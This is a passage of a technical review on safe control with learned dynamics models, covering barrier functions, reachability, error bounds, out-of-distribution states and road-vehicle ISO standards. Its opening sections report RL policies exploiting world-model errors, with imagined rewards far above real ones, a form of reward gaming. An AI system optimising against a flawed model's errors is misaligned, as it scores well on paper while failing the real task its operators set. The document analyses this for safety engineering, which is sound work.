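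Records of the real games showed that kills and deaths fell along with wins, because the policy was learning to stop fighting. No measurement taken inside the model showed this.

The model was well calibrated on the games in its training data, but on games played by the new policy it predicted 1.79 times as many fallen towers as actually fell. The remedy was to keep retraining the model on the policy's latest real games and to keep the policy close to the best version so far. Retraining the model, with the policy's training method unchanged, raised the real win rate by 9.2 points (uncertainty interval 3.5 to 14.7). This suggests that the model's unfamiliarity with the new games was a cause of the poor results.

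*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) reports a larger effect, with DreamerV3's imagined reward about 50 times what it received. The task was AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. The reward figures are averages over five training runs. This evidence is weaker because the paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed.

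| Real steps | Imagined reward | Reward in the recorded data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 50 |
| 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 50 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 67 |
| 400,000 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 67 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 50 |

The policy's return in the maze stayed below 0.05, so it was clearly failing at the task. The ratio is less informative than it seems. Its denominator is close to zero, so even a modest error produces a huge multiple. The recorded data also include the behaviour of earlier policies, whereas the imagined reward is for the current one. The AntMaze reward is normally at most 1 per step, so an imagined average of 1.5 is either an impossible prediction or a total over several steps. If it is a total, part of the ratio may come from comparing different quantities.

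Khassanov also reports that the gap nearly disappeared in a version of the task that rewards progress towards the goal. This is plausible, since a model trained on data with almost no rewards can learn little about where rewards occur. Independent researchers would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on its numbers.

### What makes the gap larger or smaller?

Coverage has the most consistent effect. Janner and colleagues measured it directly by training a model on one policy's data and testing it, without retraining, on later policies. The model's error grew as the policies moved further from the original, but more slowly when the model had more data. The battle game followed the same pattern. In WoVR+, training on generated successes raised a policy's success rate from 71% to 91% when every attempt began from a fixed set of starting positions, but only from 73% to 77% when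 the starts were random. Random starts may also be harder for other reasons. The DeepMind results are an exception because the model was inaccurate even on its training data.

Longer rollouts usually make exploitation worse, but the effect also depends on the model's accuracy. *WoVR* describes imagined rollouts that drift early and end in success when the real attempt would have failed. It therefore starts some rollouts near decisive moments, such as contact with an object, so that the model has fewer steps in which to make errors. An accurate model can still support long rollouts. PrimeSim simulated whole tasks, and its predictions stayed within a few points of LIBERO. A bad enough model makes even one step harmful, as when MBPO failed in the DeepMind suite with single-step rollouts.

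There is less evidence on the effect of optimisation strength. A longer or wider search should find more overrated behaviour, and the battle game is consistent with this, since the policy worked until training continued too far. PrimeSim's small gap came after only 200 training steps, and nobody knows how large it would have been after 20,000. Comparing the two experiments can't isolate the effect of training length, because they also differ in the task, the model and the data. A better test would keep the model and data fixed, train for increasing lengths of time, and measure the real score at each stage.

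All these results come from games, simulators and laboratory robots, not from controllers in everyday use. The published numbers may also overrepresent good models, because developers can choose not to train a controller in a bad one. *Dream to Remember* (2026), for example, judged one world model too inaccurate to optimise a policy inside it, and so never did. Nobody can therefore estimate from these experiments how often deployed controllers exploit their models.

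## What does classical safe control guarantee, and what does it assume?

In the classical safe control problem, as Kang sets it out, the engineer knows the dynamics f and has a set C of safe states, such as all the positions in which a drone isn't touching a tree. The controller has to keep the state in C at every future step. Classical methods let engineers prove that it will if certain assumptions hold, mainly that f is correct. A learned model may not satisfy that assumption.

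### Why checking the next step isn't enough

A simple safety check would predict the next state for each action and reject any action that leads outside C. Kang shows why this fails with the example of a drone that flies straight towards a tree because nothing is in its way at the next time step. By the time the check predicts a crash, the drone can't turn fast enough to avoid the tree. It has entered an *irrecoverable* state, which is safe in itself but leads to a crash whatever the drone does next.

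Suppose the drone flies forward 1 metre per step and can move sideways by up to 0.5 metres per step. The tree is 2 metres wide, so the drone has to be at least 1 metre from its centre line on arrival. Let d be the distance to the tree and y the drone's sideways distance from the centre line. The drone can gain at most d/2 metres sideways before it arrives, so it can still clear the tree only if

v(d, y) = 1 − y − d/2 ≤ 0

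At d = 2 and y = 0, v is 0 and the drone can only just escape. The simple check would let it fly straight on to d = 1 and y = 0, because there is no tree 1 metre ahead, but v there is 0.5 and a crash is certain. A check on v rejects this action and allows only a full turn, to d = 1 and y = 0.5, where v is still 0.

A full turn never increases v, so a drone that starts with v ≤ 0 can always keep v ≤ 0 until it passes the tree. Control theorists call the set of states with v ≤ 0 *control-invariant*, meaning that from every state in the set, some action leads to another state in it.

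The function v is a simple *barrier function*. Finding such a function requires looking far ahead, but engineers can do this once, in advance. During flight, the controller only has to check that v(f(s, a)) ≤ 0 for the next state. Kang uses the term for several kinds of function that replace a long-term requirement with a one-step check.

### Lyapunov functions, barriers and reachability

A *control Lyapunov function* V is for stability, which means bringing the system to a target state and keeping it there. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, state the condition for systems that change continuously in time:

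min over a of V̇(s, a) ≤ −κ(V(s))

V̇(s, a) is the rate at which V changes when the controller applies action a in state s. The function κ is zero at zero and increasing. So every state must have an action that reduces V, and reduces it faster when V is larger. Any controller that always picks such an action will bring the system to the target, as long as its actions don't change abruptly from one state to the next.

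This rule is stricter than safety requires because it never allows V to increase. A robot following it might be unable to back away from its target to get around an obstacle, even though backing away would be safe.

A *control barrier function* h only requires the system to stay in a set. It is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside, and its condition is

max over a of ḣ(s, a) ≥ −α(h(s))

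where α is also zero at zero and increasing. This allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. Suppose h is a vehicle's distance from a wall in metres, and α(h) = h per second. The vehicle may approach at 4 metres per second from 4 metres away, but only at 1 metre per second from 1 metre away. Its distance can then shrink no faster than e^(−t), which never reaches zero.

Ames and colleagues prove that if a controller always satisfies this condition, a system that starts in the set will stay there. They again assume that the controller's actions don't change abruptly, and also that h has a nonzero slope at the boundary. For a closed and bounded set, they also prove that if any such controller can keep the system in the set, h satisfies the condition there, so the condition is no stricter than necessary.

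This leads to a simple safety filter. Another controller, possibly a learned one, proposes an action, and the filter sends the machine the closest action that satisfies the condition on h. If the proposed action already satisfies the condition, the filter doesn't change it.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* adds an external disturbance, such as wind, and assumes it will be as harmful as possible. It computes the *backward reachable tube*, which contains the states from which, according to *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), the system will enter the failure set under some worst-case disturbance, whatever the controller does. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) distinguishes the tube from a reachable *set*, which contains only the states that lead to the target region at exactly the end of the time period. Safety analysis needs the tube because it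 also includes states that lead to failure before the period ends.

Let ℓ(s) be the distance from s to the nearest failure state, with a negative sign if s is itself a failure. In discrete time, the value W with k steps left is

W_k(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of min over d of W_(k−1)(f(s, a, d)) }

starting from W_0 = ℓ. The value is the smallest margin the system will have from now until the end, if the controller always picks the best action a and the disturbance d is always the worst possible response to it. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), a positive value means that the controller can keep the system a positive distance from failure throughout the period. At zero or below, the disturbance can force a failure.

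Allowing for a disturbance makes the safe set smaller. If gusts can push the drone back towards the centre line by 0.25 metres per step, in the worst case it moves only 0.25 metres away from the line per step, so it has to start turning 4 metres from the tree instead of 2. The calculation can also take a lot of computing power. A solver that stores W on a grid with 100 points per state variable needs a million points for three variables and a trillion for six.

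### What the guarantees assume

All three conditions involve f. To calculate V̇, ḣ or W, engineers must predict how the system will respond to each action, so the proofs are about the system the equations describe. If the real system differs, the proofs may not apply to it.

In *Learning Stabilizable Nonlinear Dynamics with Contraction-Based Regularization* (2019), Singh, Richards and colleagues used ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to fit a model to 150 measurements of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). From the model they calculated a figure-eight flight path and a feedback controller to follow it. The quadrotor repeatedly flipped and crashed, and in one crash it was 1.6 metres from where it should have been. They then fitted a second model to the same measurements, but also required that some controller could stabilise the model along any path it generated. With this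 model, the quadrotor grazed the floor once but stayed near the path.

Small errors needn't be fatal. Suppose again that α(h) = h, and that the model misjudges ḣ by at most 0.1 metres per second. A filter that enforces the condition on the model then ensures only that the real rate satisfies

ḣ ≥ −h − 0.1

When h reaches −0.1, the right-hand side is zero, so h can't fall any further. The vehicle can cross the boundary by 10 centimetres at most, so engineers could draw the boundary 10 centimetres in front of the wall. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives general conditions under which a system with disturbances stays in a slightly enlarged version of the original set.

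Ames and colleagues also point out that if noise or model error pushes a system out of the safe set, a controller that satisfies the condition will drive it back. This helps if a car drifts over a lane marking, but not if leaving the safe set means hitting a wall.

The safe set also has to be right. If someone leaves a box on the cart's track at 4.5 metres and nobody updates the set, a filter that accounts only for the wall will let the cart hit the box. Finally, the controller needs an accurate measurement of the state. Suppose a filter has the cart's true dynamics, but the cart is at 4.2 metres while its sensor reads 4.0. The filter would accept a push of 0.45, because it calculates that the cart will slide 0.9 metres and stop at 4.9. But the cart starts from 4.2, so it would hit the wall at 5.

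### A filter with the wrong model

Unlike the drone, the cart has no irrecoverable states. A push of 0 keeps it in place, so it can stop safely anywhere short of the wall. The barrier function h(s) = 5 − s is therefore exactly right, and a filter only has to check that the next position is below 5.

Suppose the filter makes this check with the learned model, which predicts s + a everywhere. At s = 3.5, on the slick part of the track, it gives these results:

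| Proposed push | Predicted position | Filter's decision | What really happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | Accept | The cart slides to 4.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | Accept | The cart would slide to 5.5, so it hits the wall |
| 2 | 5.5 | Reject | The wheels would have spun and the cart stayed at 3.5 |

The filter accepts the push that causes a crash and rejects one that would have been harmless. The safe set, barrier function and sensor reading are all correct, so the model's wrong prediction is the only cause of the crash. A planner that used the same model would have made the same mistake, so the filter is not an independent check on the planner.

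A more cautious filter could have stopped the cart before the wall. For example, it might allow only pushes that the model predicts will cover at most 40% of the remaining distance in one step. From 3.5, this would limit the push to 0.6, and the cart would stop at 4.7. But a limit of 50% would allow a push of 0.75, which takes the cart exactly to the wall. The right limit depends on how wrong the model is on the slick track, and there are no recordings from there.

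### Adding a margin for model error

*Robust* control treats the model's error as a disturbance. Engineers write the next state as f̂(s, a) + d and assume that d never exceeds a bound w. The filter then accepts an action only if every next state within w of the prediction is safe.

This would work well for the cart if engineers knew that gentle pushes never produced an error above 1 metre. At 3.5, the filter would accept only forward pushes below 0.5, and the cart would stop short of 4.5. But hard pushes make the wheels spin, and the error can then reach 3 metres, so a single bound for all pushes has to be 3 metres. With that bound, the filter would reject any push with a predicted position of 2 or more, and the cart could never reach its target at 3, although the recordings contain many safe trips there. Singh and colleagues note more generally that large uncertainty about the dynamics can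 lead to overly conservative control.

A bound that varies with the state and action is less conservative than a constant one. Chou and colleagues use the bound described earlier, which grows with distance from the nearest recorded state-action pair. They calculate a *tube* around each planned path, which should contain the real path if the bound is right. The bound holds only in a *trusted domain*, the region within a chosen distance of the data, so their planner keeps the whole tube inside that region.

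They compared this with four alternatives on a simulated car, over 50 pairs of start and goal:

| Error bound | Planner stays in the trusted domain? | Runs in which the car left its tube |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with distance from the data | Yes | 0 |
| Average training error everywhere | Yes | 6 |
| Largest training error everywhere | Yes | 0, but the planner found no path in 19 cases |
| Largest training error everywhere | No | 48 |
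| Grows with distance from the data | No | 43 |

In the last row, the error bound increases with distance from the data, but Chou and colleagues estimated its growth rate only inside the trusted domain. Outside that domain, the error grew faster than they had estimated.

The largest training error can be too large or too small to serve as an error bound. On a simulated quadrotor, it was so large that the planner found no path in any of 65 cases. In a rope-dragging task, it was too small, and the rope left its tube in 6 of 10 runs even though the planner aimed to stay in the trusted domain. It can be too small because the true error between recorded points can be larger than the error at any of them.

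The guarantee for Chou and colleagues' method is also probabilistic. The method estimates several constants from random samples, choosing each to be correct with probability 0.975. The probability that the overall guarantee holds is the product of these, or about 0.88 for five constants. The method never broke its bound in the experiments, so the estimates were probably more cautious than this figure suggests.

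### Confidence regions from Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that supplies its own estimate of error. For each input it gives a mean prediction μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near the data and usually grows away from them. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, start from a rough physical model of a system and use a Gaussian process to learn its errors. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every state and action at once:

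‖ f(s, a) − μ(s, a) ‖ ≤ β × σ(s, a)

The multiplier β sets the width of the confidence region. They combine this with a Lyapunov function V, which must fall at every step. Since the next state is uncertain, they test the highest value that V could take there:

V(μ(s, a)) + L_V × β × σ(s, a) < V(s) − L_Δ × τ

Here L_V limits how fast V changes between nearby states. A computer can't test every state, so it tests a grid. The last term is a safety margin for states up to a distance τ from a grid point. If the test succeeds at every grid point where V is at most c, then with probability at least 1 − δ, a system that starts anywhere in the region where V is at most c will stay there and converge to the target.

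The method begins with a policy that is already known to work in a small region. The program finds the largest region that passes the test, then takes a measurement inside that region, at the safe state and action where the model's predictions are least certain. The new data shrink σ, which lets the program improve the policy and extend the region, and the cycle repeats. Berkenkamp and colleagues tried this on a simulated pendulum balancing upright, starting from a physical model with too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements the region was much larger and the policy better, and the pendulum had never fallen. Singh and colleagues describe a related method by Jaime Fisac and colleagues, which uses Gaussian processes with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to find a region where a learning controller can explore freely.

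The confidence region depends on assumptions as well as data. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that safe learning of this kind is impossible in general without further assumptions, and theirs are fairly strong. The dynamics must not jump between nearby states and actions. The controller must observe the full state, and the measurement noise must be well behaved. The engineer must also know a limit on how irregular the model's error can be, relative to the *kernel*, the function that sets how strongly the Gaussian process relates one input to another.

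The cart's response jumps, so it violates the first of these. The cart's model has no error at any recorded point, so a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel would probably predict a small error at 3.5 too, with a narrow confidence region that doesn't contain the true position.

Berkenkamp and colleagues relaxed the theory even in the pendulum experiment. The value of β that the theorem requires gave very wide confidence regions, so they set β to 2. They acknowledge that the probability then applies to each state separately, not to all states together. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than two standard deviations about 2.3% of the time, so one would expect about 23 of 1,000 grid points to exceed that limit. With β relaxed, the theorem doesn't guarantee the pendulum's safe record, though the record is encouraging.

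### Why bounds are harder for neural networks

A standard neural network outputs a prediction without an uncertainty estimate σ, so engineers have to bound its error some other way. Chou and colleagues, for example, use a limit on how fast the error can change. They note that other researchers have analysed networks' weights to find guaranteed limits on how fast the *output* can change, though these methods don't yet scale well. But the error is the difference between the network's prediction and the true dynamics, and nobody can work out from the weights how fast the true dynamics change.

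Engineers therefore have to estimate the limit from measurements of the real system. For the quadrotor, Chou and colleagues used 10,000 new samples on top of 245,000 training points, and the resulting bound covers only the region they sampled. Extending the bound far beyond the data would require either measurements from there, which would make the region part of the data, or knowledge of the physics. Engineers sometimes have that knowledge. For example, a motor's maximum force limits how fast a robot can accelerate, regardless of what a network predicts.

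### When the barrier is learned too

Designing a barrier function by hand is difficult for a complicated machine, so some researchers learn it from recordings. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, tested whether a learned dynamics model should play any part in this. Their barrier B is based on the reachability calculation, without the disturbance:

B(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of B(s') }

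A state is safe if it isn't a failure and some action leads to another safe state. Checking this requires a maximum over actions, which is difficult because the recordings show what happened after only some of them. V-OCBF uses only the recorded next states and gives extra weight in training to those with high values of B. This approximates the best action in the data without a dynamics model.

V-OCBF uses its model, a learned neural network, only at run time, when the filter must calculate how B will change under each possible action. For comparison, Tayal and colleagues also trained a barrier through the learned model's predictions, then used the same model in the filter.

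They ran the test on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer, with a round obstacle in the middle of its area. A policy that imitated the recordings proposed the steering, and without a filter it avoided collisions in only 49% of episodes. With a filter, the results over 500 episodes were:

| Where the learned model was used | Safe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
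| Nowhere (true dynamics at run time) | 99.5% | 55.9 |
| At run time only | 98.3% | 54.9 |
| In training the barrier and at run time | 94.6% | 46.4 |

Using the learned model in training raised the share of unsafe episodes from 1.7% to 5.4%. Tayal and colleagues explain that training through the model evaluates actions missing from the recordings. The model's predictions for these actions can be wrong, and the barrier then learns from the wrong targets.

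This concern is reasonable in general, but it doesn't fit their own experiment well. The recordings came from 1,500 runs with starting states spread evenly over the whole space and steering chosen at random from the full permitted range, so few actions can have been unfamiliar. Another possible cause is the maximum in the formula, which could select and spread overestimates of B, as happens in value learning. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

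Tayal and colleagues also tested how much the run-time model's accuracy matters. When they stopped its training early, its prediction error tripled and safety fell from 98.3% to 96.3%, which was still higher than with the barrier trained through the more accurate model. But they measured prediction error on randomly chosen states and actions from a space the recordings covered well. So the test doesn't show how the filter would perform if the car reached conditions absent from the data, as the cart did on the slick track.

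The paper describes the learned barrier as "not a formally verified certificate". The proof behind the filter requires an exact barrier and exact dynamics, and the experiment had neither. The filter raised the share of safe episodes from 49% to 98.3%, which is very useful, but about one episode in 58 was still unsafe.

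## Is model error a separate safety concern from physical danger?

Kang and colleagues treat model error as a separate concern from physical safety, though one could argue that it belongs under physical safety because it can cause collisions. The cart's filter, for example, accepted a push into the wall because its model was wrong. Kang and colleagues note that some earlier methods also learn Lyapunov-like functions from data, but call the similarity superficial because the methods "serve orthogonal purposes". The earlier methods keep a system within physical limits, while theirs keeps a learned controller reliable.

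### The argument, premise by premise

Kang and colleagues make their case in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

- Physical constraints describe the system, and designers write them by hand.
- The limits of a learned model's validity depend on its training data.
- Satisfying one of these constraints doesn't imply satisfying the other.
- So each constraint needs its own safeguard.

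The contrast between designers and data is less sharp than the first two premises imply. Data alone don't determine the second constraint, because the user chooses the density threshold c. Engineers can also learn a barrier function from recordings, as Tayal and colleagues did, although someone still has to decide which states count as failures.

The two constraints can change independently. Physical limits depend on the track and what is on it, while the model's limits depend on how well its predictions match the track. If engineers recorded gentle pushes between 3 and 5 metres and retrained the cart's model, its predictions there could become accurate, but the wall would still be at 5 metres. If someone left a box on the track at 4.5 metres, the cart would have fewer safe positions, but the model would predict the effect of a push from 3.2 metres as badly as before.

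The third premise is a claim about logic, so examples can settle it.

### Unfamiliar, mispredicted and dangerous

People often run together three properties of a state-action pair:

- It is *unfamiliar* if it is out of distribution.
- It is *mispredicted* if the model's predicted next state is further from the real one than the task can tolerate.
- It is *dangerous* if the action could cause physical harm, either at once or by leading to an irrecoverable state.

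Three yes-or-no properties give eight combinations, and the cart can supply an example of each.

| Case | Unfamiliar? | Mispredicted? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A push of 1 from 0, as in the recordings | No | No | No |
| A push of 1 from 4, after engineers have recorded many crashes there and retrained the model | No | No | Yes |
| A push of 1 from 0, after someone greases the track so that the cart slides twice as far | No | Yes | No |
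| A push of 1 from 3 on the greased track, which takes the cart to the wall | No | Yes | Yes |
| A push of 1 from 0 on a repainted track, with a model that takes in camera images but has learned to ignore colour | Yes | No | No |
| A push of 1 from 4, if the track there gripped normally | Yes | No | Yes |
| A push of 3 from 0, which spins the wheels | Yes | Yes | No |
| A push of 1 from 3.5, which the misled filter accepts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

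So none of the properties implies another, and the third premise holds. In the second row, the model predicts the crash perfectly, and a rule against unfamiliar actions would allow it, so staying near the data doesn't guarantee physical safety. Relying on a physical filter alone also fails in the seventh row, because the filter would allow a push that only spins the wheels.

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) points out that some inputs are strictly out of distribution, yet one can hope the model will handle them well. The repainted track is an example, and an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would stop the cart there unnecessarily.

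Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that designers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions, not by whether it rejects unfamiliar inputs. They call this *out-of-model-scope* detection. In their experiments, comparing monitors by how well they spot unfamiliar inputs didn't identify the best one for catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that a trained classifier often gets some of its own training examples wrong. Safety authorities still have reason to ask about unfamiliar inputs, because networks tend to do worse on them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) names the European aviation regulator, EASA, among the authorities that stress the need for such monitoring.

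Most of this work concerns classifiers, whose answers are either right or wrong. A dynamics model is nearly always slightly wrong, so "mispredicted" has to be defined with a tolerance, which may depend on physical danger. On the slick track, a push of 0.5 carries the cart half a metre further than predicted. This is harmless if the cart starts at 3.5, but if it starts at 4.2, it hits the wall. So although the three properties are logically independent, an engineer will want to know where the wall is when deciding how much error is acceptable.

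### Separate in logic, correlated in practice

Real cases are spread unevenly over the eight rows because a state with one of the three properties is more likely to have the others. Operators try not to crash, so dangerous states are usually rare in recordings, and models are often worse where there is little data.

Kang and colleagues relied on this correlation in their experiments. They had no objective way to tell whether a run had left the training distribution, so they counted physical failures instead, such as a simulated hopping robot falling over or a simulated patient's blood sugar reaching a dangerous level. They justified this on the grounds that the recordings consisted mostly of states without failures. This is a reasonable substitute, but it means that the experiments can't show one concern arising without the other. They also compared their method with other ways of staying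 near the data and with no constraint at all, but not with a physical safety filter, so their results don't show how many of the failures such a filter would have prevented.

"Orthogonal" therefore describes the purposes of the two kinds of constraint quite well, but it doesn't imply that physical failures and unfamiliar states are statistically unrelated.

### Isn't the harm physical in the end?

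Someone could accept the whole table and still object to the conclusion. People worry about model error in a robot because it can lead to falls, collisions and injuries. On this view, model error is a cause of physical harm, like a worn brake pad, rather than a separate kind of harm.

Much of the literature fits this causal view. Kang writes of another "source" of safety concern, which is a claim about where harm comes from. *Towards Safe World Models* organises its survey around how an error in a learned model becomes an unsafe decision. In its example, a robot approaches an obstacle that it can no longer see. The robot's internal state loses track of the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, and the planner picks that path. The error turns into harm only at the last step, when a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop.

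Model error also causes failures that do no physical damage, but these don't show that it is a separate safety concern. The cart with spinning wheels never gets near the wall, and the policy for the team battle game lost nearly all its matches without hurting anyone. A physical constraint would not have caught either failure, so model error matters apart from physical danger. But it is a stretch to call a cart that stays still a *safety* problem. A car that stops on a motorway is one, but only because other cars might hit it, which is a physical danger.

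Even if model error matters to safety only because it can cause physical harm, it deserves separate treatment because it calls for different evidence and different remedies. Mechanics inspect brake pads even though wear matters only because it can cause crashes. For example, a controller might use a model to stop a cart short of a wall. If the model is correct, engineers can show that the cart will stop in time by calculating from the wall's position. To show that the model is correct at 3.5 metres, they need recordings from there or some relevant physics, because calculations with the model can't establish its accuracy. If the model is wrong, new recordings can correct its prediction, whereas padding the wall only makes a crash less harmful.

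A clean safety record is also weak evidence about the model. The cart could run for a year between 0 and 3 metres without an accident, and its operators would learn nothing about the slick track. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that accurate prediction doesn't establish safety either, because two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a fact the robot needs to choose the safe action. A model trained to predict reward might discard that fact.

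### Doesn't robust control already cover model error?

Control engineers object that a second safeguard seems unnecessary. If the error bound w in robust control is correct, a filter can keep the system physically safe even though the model is wrong.

The answer depends on where w comes from. A bound estimated from data can be wrong outside that data, just as the model can. Chou and colleagues found this when their planner left the region where they had estimated their bound.

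The objection is much stronger if the bound comes from physics. Suppose engineers know from the cart's motor and the track's surface that no push can move the cart more than 2 metres. They could write a filter that allows any push from positions below 3 and no forward push from 3 onwards. This filter keeps the cart off the wall whatever the learned model predicts, so nobody needs to check the model to prevent this collision.

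But this filter would still accept the planner's useless push of 3 from the start of the track, because the push is harmless. The cart would be provably safe from the wall but permanently stuck. A good bound from physics can therefore remove the physical danger of model error without stopping the planner from exploiting the model.

All engineering models are wrong somewhere, including those that people derive by hand, so the concern isn't unique to machine learning. For example, a standard pendulum formula replaces sin θ with θ, which overstates the restoring force by 0.5% at 10 degrees and by 57% at 90 degrees. A controller that used the formula for large swings would make mistakes, but an engineer can see where the derivation assumed small angles. A learned model has no such written assumption to check. *Towards Safe World Models* draws a similar contrast between simulators. One built from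 physical equations may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises.

### Two constraints that have to fit together

Despite these objections, model error is still a separate concern because it requires separate evidence. Engineers can't determine whether a model is valid for the states and actions a controller will use by checking whether those states are physically safe, or vice versa. This is true even if model error is correlated with danger and isn't a separate kind of harm.

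The original argument ends with the claim that each constraint needs its own safeguard. This is too strong if it means that engineers must design two components in isolation. One component can enforce both constraints, as in filters that count unfamiliar states as failures, and two independent safeguards can contradict each other.

Suppose that the drone flies towards a tree at 1 metre per step and can move sideways by up to 0.5 metres per step, but its recordings, made over open fields, contain only sideways movements of up to 0.25 metres per step. When it is 2 metres away and directly in line with the tree's centre, it can't stay both physically safe and in distribution. Moving sideways by 0.5 metres per step avoids the tree but is outside the recorded range. Moving by 0.25 metres per step is within that range, but the drone moves only half a metre sideways before it hits the tree.

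Each constraint on its own therefore allows the drone to fly straight to this point, where every available action violates one of them. The drone has to start turning 4 metres from the tree to satisfy both. Engineers can find that distance only by working out which states let the drone obey both constraints from then on. Emergencies are likely to make this conflict worse, because the hard braking or sharp swerve that avoids a collision may be missing from ordinary recordings.

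### How road-vehicle standards divide the problem

Car makers face a similar question about how to divide up safety work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addressed it in two standards and a later document for AI.

| Document | Current edition | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 | First, June 2022 | Hazards from a function's insufficiency, without a fault |
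| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | Both of these causes, for AI elements |

ISO 26262 deals with faults such as a failed chip or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its potential severity, how often the vehicle is exposed to the situation and how well people could control it. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), they use these ratings to assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The standard also calls for written safety requirements and tests of individual software components.

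ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that can behave hazardously although nothing in them is broken. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The standard calls the system's poor recognition a *performance insufficiency* and the circumstances that led to the mistake a *triggering condition*. In the cart's crash, the slick track is the triggering condition, the model's error there is the performance insufficiency, and all the software runs as its programmers wrote it.

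In the introduction to this standard, ISO (2022) says such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. It concedes that these insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, which would put them under ISO 26262, but keeps them separate because they need different measures. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers deviations from it, so its methods can't reveal that the intended function is itself unsafe. This reasoning is close to the argument from evidence and remedies, and it comes from people who had to decide which tests a manufacturer should run.

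The two analyses can also give different results for the same component. ISO 26262 assigns the rating QM ("quality management") to components that need no integrity level. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues that a QM component can still contribute to a hazard under ISO 21448, so engineers should re-examine AI components rated QM.

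*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) added guidance on machine learning. It still separates an AI system's malfunctions from its insufficiencies, adapting ISO 26262 for the former and ISO 21448 for the latter. It also covers some learned controllers that ISO 21448 leaves out. ISO 21448 applies only to functions that need awareness of their surroundings, which excludes, for example, an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO's draft of August 2024 lists sections on out-of-distribution data and distributional shift, with ways to mitigate each. Because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly, the published document gives principles for building a safety argument for each project rather than detailed requirements.

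All three documents are due to change. ISO's catalogue marks ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised". ISO is also preparing a third edition of ISO 26262 and lists that edition's software volume, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, as a draft open for comment by ISO members. HORIBA MIRA, an engineering consultancy, gives late 2027 as the third edition's likely publication date in its slides *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025). UL, which sells safety services, expects the new edition to adapt the software volume to machine learning, according to its post *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024).

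### Where the comparison is imperfect

The standards support analysing model error separately, but they don't treat it as a separate harm. Under ISO 21448, a limitation counts as a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with foreseeable misuse. The wheels that spin far from any wall would fall outside the standard, however wrong the model is. On this point, the standards support the objection that the harm is ultimately physical.

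ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 also divide hazards differently from Kang and colleagues. A drone that checks only its next step and flies into a tree may have a perfect model and no broken parts. Its planning method is inadequate, which is an insufficiency under ISO 21448. If one of the drone's motors fails, its learned model becomes wrong because of a fault, which ISO 26262 covers. Model errors can therefore fall on either side of the standards' division, and so can crashes that involve no model error.

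*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor problems by root cause and finds that some, such as loss of calibration with age, could belong under either standard. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside involves both a hardware fault and an environmental condition.

The division also has drawbacks. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that developers have to do extra work to keep the two sets of analyses consistent. It also describes ISO 21448 as vague about how to turn an acceptable level of risk for a whole vehicle into a performance target for one component, which the developer of a learned model would need.

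Deliberate attacks fall under another standard, ISO/SAE 21434, because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. Engineers would use ISO 21448 if glare made a driving model overlook a pedestrian, but ISO/SAE 21434 if a hacker altered the camera images to cause the same mistake.

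## Can the training data itself serve as a safety constraint?

Classical safe control keeps a system inside a set of safe states. Kang and colleagues propose keeping a learned controller inside its training distribution in the same way, so that it relies on its model only for familiar states and actions. The simplest method is a *density limit*, which rejects any action whose density P(s, a) is below a threshold c. They note that many algorithms already discourage unlikely actions or states, but most look only one step ahead.

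### How a familiar action can lead out of the data

The cart's recordings cover gentle pushes from positions between 0 and 3. They include a push of 1 from 2.5, so a density limit allows it. This push takes the cart to 3.5. The recordings contain no pushes from there, not even a push of 0, so whatever the controller does next is out of distribution.

Kang calls such a state *irrecoverable* because every possible sequence of actions from it eventually leads outside the training distribution. It is like the state of the drone that can no longer avoid the tree.

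A smaller example makes the calculation easier to follow. Suppose a system has three states, and its recordings contain four state-action pairs:

| State | Action | Probability in the data | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.45 | B |
| A | 2 | 0.25 | C |
| B | The only one | 0.01 | B |
| C | The only one | 0.29 | C |

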